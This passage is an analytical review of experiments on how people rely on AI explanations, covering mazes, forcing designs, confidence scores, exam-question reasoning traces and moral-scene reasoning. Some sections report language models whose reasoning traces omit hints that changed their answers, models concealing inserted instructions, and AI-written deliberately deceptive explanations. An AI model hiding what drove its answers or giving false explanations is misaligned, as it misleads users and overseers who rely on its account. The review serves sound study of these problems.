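Vasconcelos et al. explain their results with a cost-benefit account borrowed from behavioural economics. People can solve the task alone, check the AI's explanation or accept its answer, and they tend to choose the option that gives them the most benefit for their effort. On this account, overreliance is partly a choice and not just a failure of attention.

As an invented example, suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone facing a hard maze. Solving it herself always gives the right exit but takes 4 points of effort. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If she checks its path, she accepts the suggestion when the path is legal and solves the maze herself when it isn't. She has to solve it one time in five, which adds 0.8 points of effort on average. Checking takes 2 points of effort for written directions and 0.5 for a highlighted path.

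| Strategy | Chance of a right answer | Average effort | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alone | 100% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Accept the suggestion | 80% | 0 | 8.0 |
| Check written directions | 100% | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Check a highlighted path | 100% | 1.3 | 8.7 |

With written directions, her best strategy is to accept everything, so she follows every wrong suggestion. With a highlighted path, her best strategy is to check, and she follows none. In general, checking is better than accepting if its cost *c* satisfies

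$$c<(1-p)(R-s)$$

where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *R* is the reward for a right answer and *s* is the cost of solving the task alone. Here the limit is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. If the reward doubles to 20 points, the limit rises to 3.2 and even the written directions become worth checking, which is the effect of the bonus in Study 4. In an easy maze that costs only 1 point to solve, solving alone is worth 9 points and accepting 8, so she wouldn't accept blindly even without an explanation.

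If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time, the formula would put the limit at 0.12 points, and she would no longer check even the highlighted path. A more accurate system therefore needs explanations that are easier to check, or people will stop checking them. Not checking is sensible for a crowd worker who loses a few cents, but in a hospital the doctor makes the effort and the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. Vasconcelos et al. cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

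Some of the results have a simpler explanation. People may have tried to follow the written directions and lost their place, which would mean they were unable to check, not unwilling. The effect of the bonus is better evidence that people choose whether to check, because the same people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

### Answers that prove themselves

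Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Whether an explanation describes the AI's reasoning is, in their view, largely irrelevant. They compare mazes with a class of mathematical problems that includes colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A colouring can take an enormous amount of time to find, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once.

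Someone who traces a legal path from the start to an exit hardly needs to trust the explainer. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 outputs, a merely persuasive explainer made 80 per cent of wrong outputs look good. It can't do that in a maze, because no legal path leads to a wrong exit. The path proves that the exit is correct even if the AI found it by some other method or by luck.

An AI that is usually wrong can still help people if its explanations let them check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but whose explanations always show whether its answer is right. A person who is 80 per cent accurate alone would accept the AI's right answers, do the rest herself and reach 82 per cent. Someone who is 50 per cent accurate alone would reach 55 per cent.

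Such proof can often show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. A path that crosses a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but there may still be a legal path to the same exit. If the task were instead to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them would prove little, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Sometimes people can check the answer only by trusting another source. A highlighted sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm shows where he was born if the reader trusts the encyclopaedia it comes from.

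Showing that an AI's answer is correct doesn't show why the AI gave it, which a refused applicant or an auditor looking for discrimination still needs to know. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people making individual decisions with an AI's advice, and they accept that faithful explanations may help with audits and finding faults in a model.

### Where no check exists

Most decisions in this field have no equivalent of a legal path through a maze. No explanation can prove that a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends on future events and on much that isn't in the file. A text classifier that labels a film review positive may highlight "the special effects wowed me", which is in the review and is positive, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. To check the label, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help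 with.

In such cases people have to rely almost entirely on the explainer. The law students in the bail experiment could judge whether the stated reasons were good, but they could not confirm that the model used them or that its predictions were right.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, including all four about reoffending or release before trial, the explanations didn't allow verification, and people with the AI's help didn't do better than both the AI alone and people alone. In five tasks, including the mazes, the explanations allowed verification, and people with the AI's help did better than either alone. In the other three, which include Bansal and colleagues' reviews and LSAT questions, people with the AI's help also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations.

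The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but perhaps only because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, so they could claim that almost any explanation that helped had made checking a little easier. For example, the radiologists who did better with step-by-step reasoning could compare each step with the scan but couldn't prove the diagnosis. The abandoned Wikipedia studies suggest that verifiability isn't enough. A highlighted answer in a passage is easy to verify, but it saves little work if the passage is short.

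The usual measures of reliance also work poorly on tasks where people can't check the AI's answer. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI gives both the same rating, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A measure based on outcomes counts the loan officer's trust as right in the first case and as overreliance in the second, though she couldn't have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her reliance by whether the AI was more likely than she was to be right. This is fairer to her, but it requires estimating both probabilities, and an explanation she can't check will seldom help with that.

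### Making people stop and think

Designers can also leave the explanation as it is and make blind acceptance harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. One hid the AI's suggestion until people clicked to see it, another asked them to decide before they saw it, and the last made them wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and listed everything it recognised on the plate. All its errors came from missing the main source of carbohydrates, so people could have caught them by comparing the list with the photo.

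When the AI was wrong and its explanation appeared immediately, people accepted the wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time and found the right one 8 per cent of the time. With the designs that forced people to think, they accepted the wrong one 48 per cent of the time and found the right one 27 per cent of the time. People who answered the same questions without any AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong answers. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people performed no better with the forcing designs than with ordinary explanations.

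People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average trust was slightly lower (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91), but the difference wasn't significant. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, which was significant. These people also liked the forcing designs less, even though they gained the most from them. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might well choose a worse one.

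Vasconcelos et al. suggest that these designs work by making the AI's answers harder to accept. That would explain why they reduce overreliance without improving results overall, since they make right answers harder to accept too.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a similar pattern with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Each of their 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with the model's advice. A control group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. For the others, the researchers added a reminder to verify the information, highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence, or left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

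On the LSAT questions, where the advice was right half the time, accuracy rose from 36 to 46 per cent. It would have reached 62 per cent if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. The highlighting and the missing answer made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject more of the right advice. To measure appropriate reliance, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. This measure is generous because the ratio can rise even when people are no better at telling good advice from bad. For example, if the two rates fall from 80 and 60 per cent to 50 and 30, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.67. Even so, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the LSAT questions. With so many comparisons, that one improvement may be due to chance,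 and Bo and colleagues warn that people could learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of trivia tournaments, found that experienced people with something at stake did much better. Twenty-three skilled players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, an AI could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, though they usually did it later than was ideal. On other questions, the players answered first, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs before settling on a final answer. Their first answers were right on well under half of these questions and their final answers on 82 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for an AI picked at random.

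Explanations seem to have played a small part in this. When players revised an answer, an observer attributed 55 per cent of their decisions to agreement between AIs, 35 per cent to their own knowledge and only 4 per cent to explanations. Agreement could also mislead them. When their first answer was wrong and one AI shared the mistake, they failed to adopt a correct answer from another AI 64.5 per cent of the time.

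Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations and resembled the question in wording. A language model judged that the explanations accompanying right answers showed coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question. Citing specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of both trust and correctness, and players gave up wrong answers 12 per cent more often when explanations cited such clues. That fits Fok and Weld's argument, because players could check a cited clue against the question. But Gor and colleagues only observed these patterns, and AIs may have cited clues more often on easier questions.

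### Learning from feedback

The trivia teams also improved with practice. When their two AIs disagreed, the teams chose the right one 27 per cent of the time early in the tournament and 75 per cent later. Some of the gain may be due to the topics changing between rounds. People might therefore learn how far to trust a signal they can't check, as long as they find out afterwards whether the answer was right.

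Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with confidence scores. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so nobody could check the answer by looking. Participants learned immediately whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores meant different things:

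| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough, but found it much harder to correct for reversed scores. In the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of people given reversed scores were still right no more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups.

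Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the probability that the person thinks it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number *b* is the person's basic trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly she responds to its confidence scores. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the scores at face value, someone with *w* = 0 ignores them, and someone with a negative *w* reads them in reverse. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how wrong her expectation was. People started with an average *b* of 0.60, so they thought the AI was right about 65 per cent of the time when it claimed 50 per cent. When the scores were reversed, those who learned the pattern ended with an average *w* of −2.15. The others ended with a *w* near zero, so they had stopped believing the scores but hadn't learned to use them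 in reverse.

People could in principle learn about explanations in the same way. A doctor who sees enough cases might notice that a program gives convincing explanations for wrong diagnoses almost as often as for right ones, and begin to discount them. She could do this without knowing whether the explanations were faithful. But she would learn only how well they predict a right answer, because she gets feedback on the diagnosis and never on the reason for it.

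Explanations are also harder to learn from than a single number. Each one is different, and people have to guess which of its features matter, as the trivia players did when they trusted quotations. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, many people with badly displaced maps still felt they understood the AI, despite practising with feedback. If a company polished its explanations most where its system was weakest, the explanations would work like the reversed scores, which many people failed to learn even when they saw the answer immediately after every trial.

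Outside the laboratory, people learn the correct answer late or never. A bank finds out which borrowers default, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An applicant usually sees one decision and one explanation, so she has no series of cases to learn from.

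## The exam-question experiment and language models that explain themselves

A language model usually writes its own explanation. If someone asks a chatbot whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado, the same model writes both the yes or no and the several sentences of reasons that follow. LIME has to fit its explanation to the outputs of the model it describes, but a language model's reasons are just more generated text, and nothing guarantees that they match the calculation behind the answer.

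The text also tends to be convincing. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people favour long and detailed explanations, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. This training probably rewards plausible reasons whether or not they are true.

A chatbot usually gives reasons why its answer is right, rather than a description of how the model arrived at it. Many users don't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine took its responses as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems and links to sources encouraged this belief. A few participants who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like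 an explanation". In terms of the contract account, most of the participants assumed a contract for faithfulness but got only an argument for the answer.

Reasoning traces look more promising, because the model writes them before the answer and they can influence it. But many users never see the full trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, while DeepSeek shows the full trace of its R1 model. Anyone who judges an answer by a summary has to trust both the trace and the process that shortened it.

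### How often traces mention what changed the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added irrelevant cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to measure how often this happens in models that write reasoning traces. They counted only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

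$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{answers changed by a hint that the trace mentions}}{\text{all answers changed by a hint}}$$

Young gives their results as 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. When further training made a model use hints more often, its traces mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

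Both of those models date from early 2025. Young retested DeepSeek-R1 for comparison, along with 11 other models, all with weights that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29 per cent of those given with a hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

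These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend partly on which hints the researchers choose. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The rates also don't measure whether a trace leaves out influences that nobody planted.

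Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged a hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, people who read only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. For their experiment, Palod and colleagues had a model summarise each trace in under 250 words, "highlighting key events and outcomes", and such a summary could also easily leave out a passing mention of a hint.

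*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that changes the model's reasoning trace instead of the question. The researchers inserted instructions into the trace to leave out something a good answer would normally contain. In one example, the inserted text gave a reason to avoid naming Einstein. They then checked whether the model would disclose this reason. As the title indicates, the traces affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. So even if a trace affects the answer, an explanation the model gives afterwards may conceal how.

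Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can help developers watch for dangerous behaviour even if they don't perfectly reflect the model's computation. A developer who monitors thousands of traces can learn something if bad behaviour shows up in many of them. But a patient or student reading a single trace needs that one to be complete, and a rate of 40 or even 90 per cent isn't enough to know whether it is.

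### Judging answers to exam questions

Palod and colleagues tested how such explanations affect people who can't check the answer, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. This ruled out most of the verification that had helped people in the maze experiments.

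Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw explanations written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One of these groups saw explanations that gave arguments for the answer, and the other saw explanations that gave arguments both for and against it.

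| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The last column shows a likelihood ratio like the one in the earlier illustration, but with a person's acceptance as the evidence instead of a good-looking explanation. The ratio was highest with arguments for and against, but still not far above 1, the value at which acceptance is worthless as evidence.

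Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of the answers were right, this share depends only on the ratio. If *R* and *W* are the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers,

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{W}{R+W}=\frac{1}{1+R/W}$$

False trust was 47.3 per cent with no explanation, 43.9 with an argument for the answer, 43.6 with a summary, 41.9 with a full trace and 40.9 with arguments for and against. Every kind of explanation reduced it, yet the paper's introduction says that traces and post hoc explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. A footnote acknowledges that the group without explanations had the highest figure and attributes this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may well be true, but it implies that the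 explanations helped them.

People also accepted wrong answers at about the same rate with a trace (54.0 per cent) as without one (54.2 per cent). The rate was slightly lower with summaries, and higher only with the one-sided argument, by 3.8 points. Each percentage comes from about 100 responses, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. All the differences in the column for wrong answers are smaller than that. The experiment is too small to show whether any of these explanations causes or prevents overreliance.

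The traces increased acceptance of right answers from 60.4 to 75.0 per cent. The difference is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, though it affects which explanation one should prefer. People judged about 60 per cent of the answers correctly both with traces and with arguments for and against. But if the model had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have judged 72 per cent correctly with traces, 66 per cent with arguments for and against, and 59 per cent with no explanation, compared with 90 per cent if they had accepted every answer.

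Traces also seemed to help on problems that participants said they couldn't solve. They judged 46.7 per cent of the answers to these problems correctly without an explanation, 58.9 per cent with a trace, and 56.7 per cent with arguments for and against, which Palod and colleagues recommend for such users. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they did better without an explanation (80.0 per cent) than with a trace (63.6 per cent). But these groups are even smaller, so the figures are at best a reason to run a larger experiment.

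### Which explanations seemed to help

After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached that answer. The last two columns below are derived from the paper's breakdown of its results.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 84% | 82% |
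| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66% | 62% |
| Full trace | 56.5% | 62% | 51% |

The one-sided arguments ranked first, although they couldn't have described how R1 reached its answer, because DeepSeek V3 was given only the problem and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. The traces, which R1 wrote while working towards its answers, ranked last. Participants may have interpreted the question as asking whether the text helped them understand the solution. Raw traces are long and repetitive, and R1 often rechecks earlier steps, so a tidy argument is easier to follow.

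The one-sided arguments were almost exactly like the merely persuasive explainer in the earlier illustration, so finding one helpful should hardly change anyone's confidence in the answer. People found traces helpful somewhat more often when the answer was right. If that difference is real, a helpful trace is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Participants relied on these ratings much more than they should have. They accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers whose traces they found helpful, compared with 35.6 per cent of the others. Trust in the explainer may have passed to the system, but participants rated each trace only after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

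### Arguing against the answer

Asking a model to argue against its own answer is appealing because it takes little extra work and doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. The method could work if arguments against wrong answers tend to identify real errors while arguments against right answers are visibly weak.

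An example from the paper shows what a weak one looks like. The problem was to calculate

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

R1 correctly gave π²/4 − 2. The argument in favour used the symmetry of the function to remove the *e*<sup>x</sup> and then integrated what remained. The argument against was that somebody might misapply the symmetry, or get a sign wrong and arrive at π²/4 + 2, not that R1 had made either mistake. A careful reader might notice this and accept the answer, but a nervous one might reject it because so much could have gone wrong.

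The results are consistent with both reactions. People who saw arguments for and against accepted right answers 7.3 points less often than those who saw traces, and wrong answers 7.1 points less often. They were more cautious, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues found something similar with forcing designs, which reduced overreliance without improving overall performance. Compared with people who saw no explanation, though, those who saw arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Among the other explanations, only the summary and, by a fifth of a point, the trace had both effects.

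In earlier experiments, neither Bansal and colleagues' reasons for two answers nor the radiologists' lists of five diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. Those explanations supported alternatives but didn't argue against the recommended answer, so the exam experiment tested something slightly different. It would need many more participants to show that the difference matters.

### Flawed reasoning about moral scenes

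People may also overlook errors in the reasoning itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this by planting errors in explanations of moral judgements. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest lacked an important step, contained a step that contradicted another, or included a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

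Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

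People noticed most contradictions and invented details, but only about four in ten of the missing steps. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but they have to know what should be there to notice a missing step. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the step too obvious to need stating. People may notice fewer errors in everyday use, because the researchers explicitly asked about errors and chatbots don't.

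Omissions in a trace can be harder to detect than this. When a hint changes a model's answer, the trace may contain a complete argument for that answer without mentioning the hint. The reader could then examine every line and find nothing wrong, like the law students who read the misleading bail explanation.

Park and colleagues emphasise that people often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. In their results, the verdict did affect trust more than the reasoning, but flaws in the reasoning also lowered it. When the reasoning was sound, average trust was 4.45 if the verdict matched the label in the dataset the scenes came from, and 1.97 if it didn't. With a matching verdict, an invented detail in the reasoning lowered trust by about a third, from 4.45 to 3.02. A missing step also lowered trust significantly.

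People also reported more errors when the verdict didn't match the label. They reported errors in 82 per cent of contradictory reasoning and 27 per cent of sound reasoning, compared with 55 and 4 per cent when the verdict matched. The gap between contradictory and sound reasoning was about the same in both cases, at 55 and 51 points. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more willing to report errors rather than better at finding them.

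Park and colleagues also varied the tone, adding words such as "definitely" and "clear" to some versions of the reasoning and "might" and "perhaps" to others. Participants reported errors 40.5 per cent of the time when the tone was confident, 47.0 per cent when it was neutral and 50.4 per cent when it was cautious. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording. As in the hiring experiment, surveying only trust would not have revealed a change in how people treated the explanation. But the averages for tone seem to include sound reasoning, so the lower rate of reported errors with confident wording may partly reflect fewer false alarms.

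People who missed a planted error reported almost as much trust (3.12) as people who had seen sound reasoning (3.23), which shows that those who missed an error were seldom uneasy about the system in general. People who noticed an error reported only 1.99. This doesn't prove that noticing it lowered their trust, because people who already distrusted AI may have been more inclined to report an error.

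A second model could check the reasoning instead, but six models Park and colleagues tested had the same weakness as the human participants. They detected 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions but only 30 to 68 per cent of missing steps. Asking the checker specifically about missing steps raised the detection rate to 90 per cent in one test, but it then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. Anyone who relies on such a checker also has to trust another explainer, as in the regress Durán and Pozzi describe.

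### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources give readers something to check outside the model. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

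| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The ratio starts below 1 because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so the wrong answers generally sounded more likely. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues describe as a rise in both appropriate reliance and overreliance. The rise was larger for right answers, and overall accuracy went up slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which brought accuracy to 52.6 per cent.

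Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't use them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot's links may not be. Some participants trusted an answer more just because it had links, so false links could do harm.

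People clicked slightly less often when there was also an explanation, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, a good-looking explanation can make people less likely to do the one check that would show whether the explanation is true.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the answers that came with contradictory explanations, even though the explanations disproved them, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison is rough, because the contradictions occurred in only three questions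 and the researchers hadn't planned them. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment reported contradictions about 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because they had been asked to look for errors.

### False explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, measured how much more convincing a false answer becomes when it comes with a false explanation. About half of the 1,192 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

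Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. False explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, or more than 40% each, so most of the harm came from the verdict. The researchers had chosen the best of several explanations for each headline, as a propagandist might, so unselected ones could be less effective. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and current models write much more fluently.

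The title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones has weaker support. The researchers found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, but they hadn't planned this comparison. The comparison also favours deception, because someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The hiring experiment had the same problem with scores that were too low.

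The paper also appears to mislabel an example from a separate set of trivia questions. It treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and it labels an explanation deceptive for saying that black boxes are bright orange so that searchers can find them. Flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines, but it suggests that the checking was imperfect.

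When a deceptive explanation's reasons didn't logically support its verdict, participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when the reasons did. (The paper's text calls this an increase, but its section heading and the negative figure both show a decrease.) People who claimed more knowledge of a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. They rated their own knowledge, so they may have been overconfident rather than well informed.

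Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked whether people trust a false explanation less than an ordinary one. Ninety-nine participants imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI. They saw suggestions with different kinds of explanation, including some that the researchers had instructed the model to make deliberately false. When participants rated each response separately, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust. When they ranked several responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones, but above a response that contained no reasons, only a claim to have thought carefully.

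Later papers report these results differently. Palod and colleagues write that users found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw each response in isolation. This is accurate for responses seen in isolation, but it leaves out the rankings. It also assumes that the ordinary explanations were genuine, which Sharma and colleagues list as a limitation because they didn't measure it. They compared explanations that a model wrote when told to lie with explanations it wrote without that instruction, and both may have been unfaithful.

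Park and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a confident delivery increases trust even when the content is wrong. The study didn't compare confident wording with cautious wording. The closest it came was the response that included a claim of careful thought, and participants listed the phrase "thought long and deeply" in their comments among the things that made a response less trustworthy.

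Participants may have ranked the deliberately false explanations lower for fitting the headline badly, without suspecting a lie. They could compare explanations only because the researchers showed them several together. Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, and when participants saw explanations that way, their ratings showed no measurable loss of trust in the false ones.
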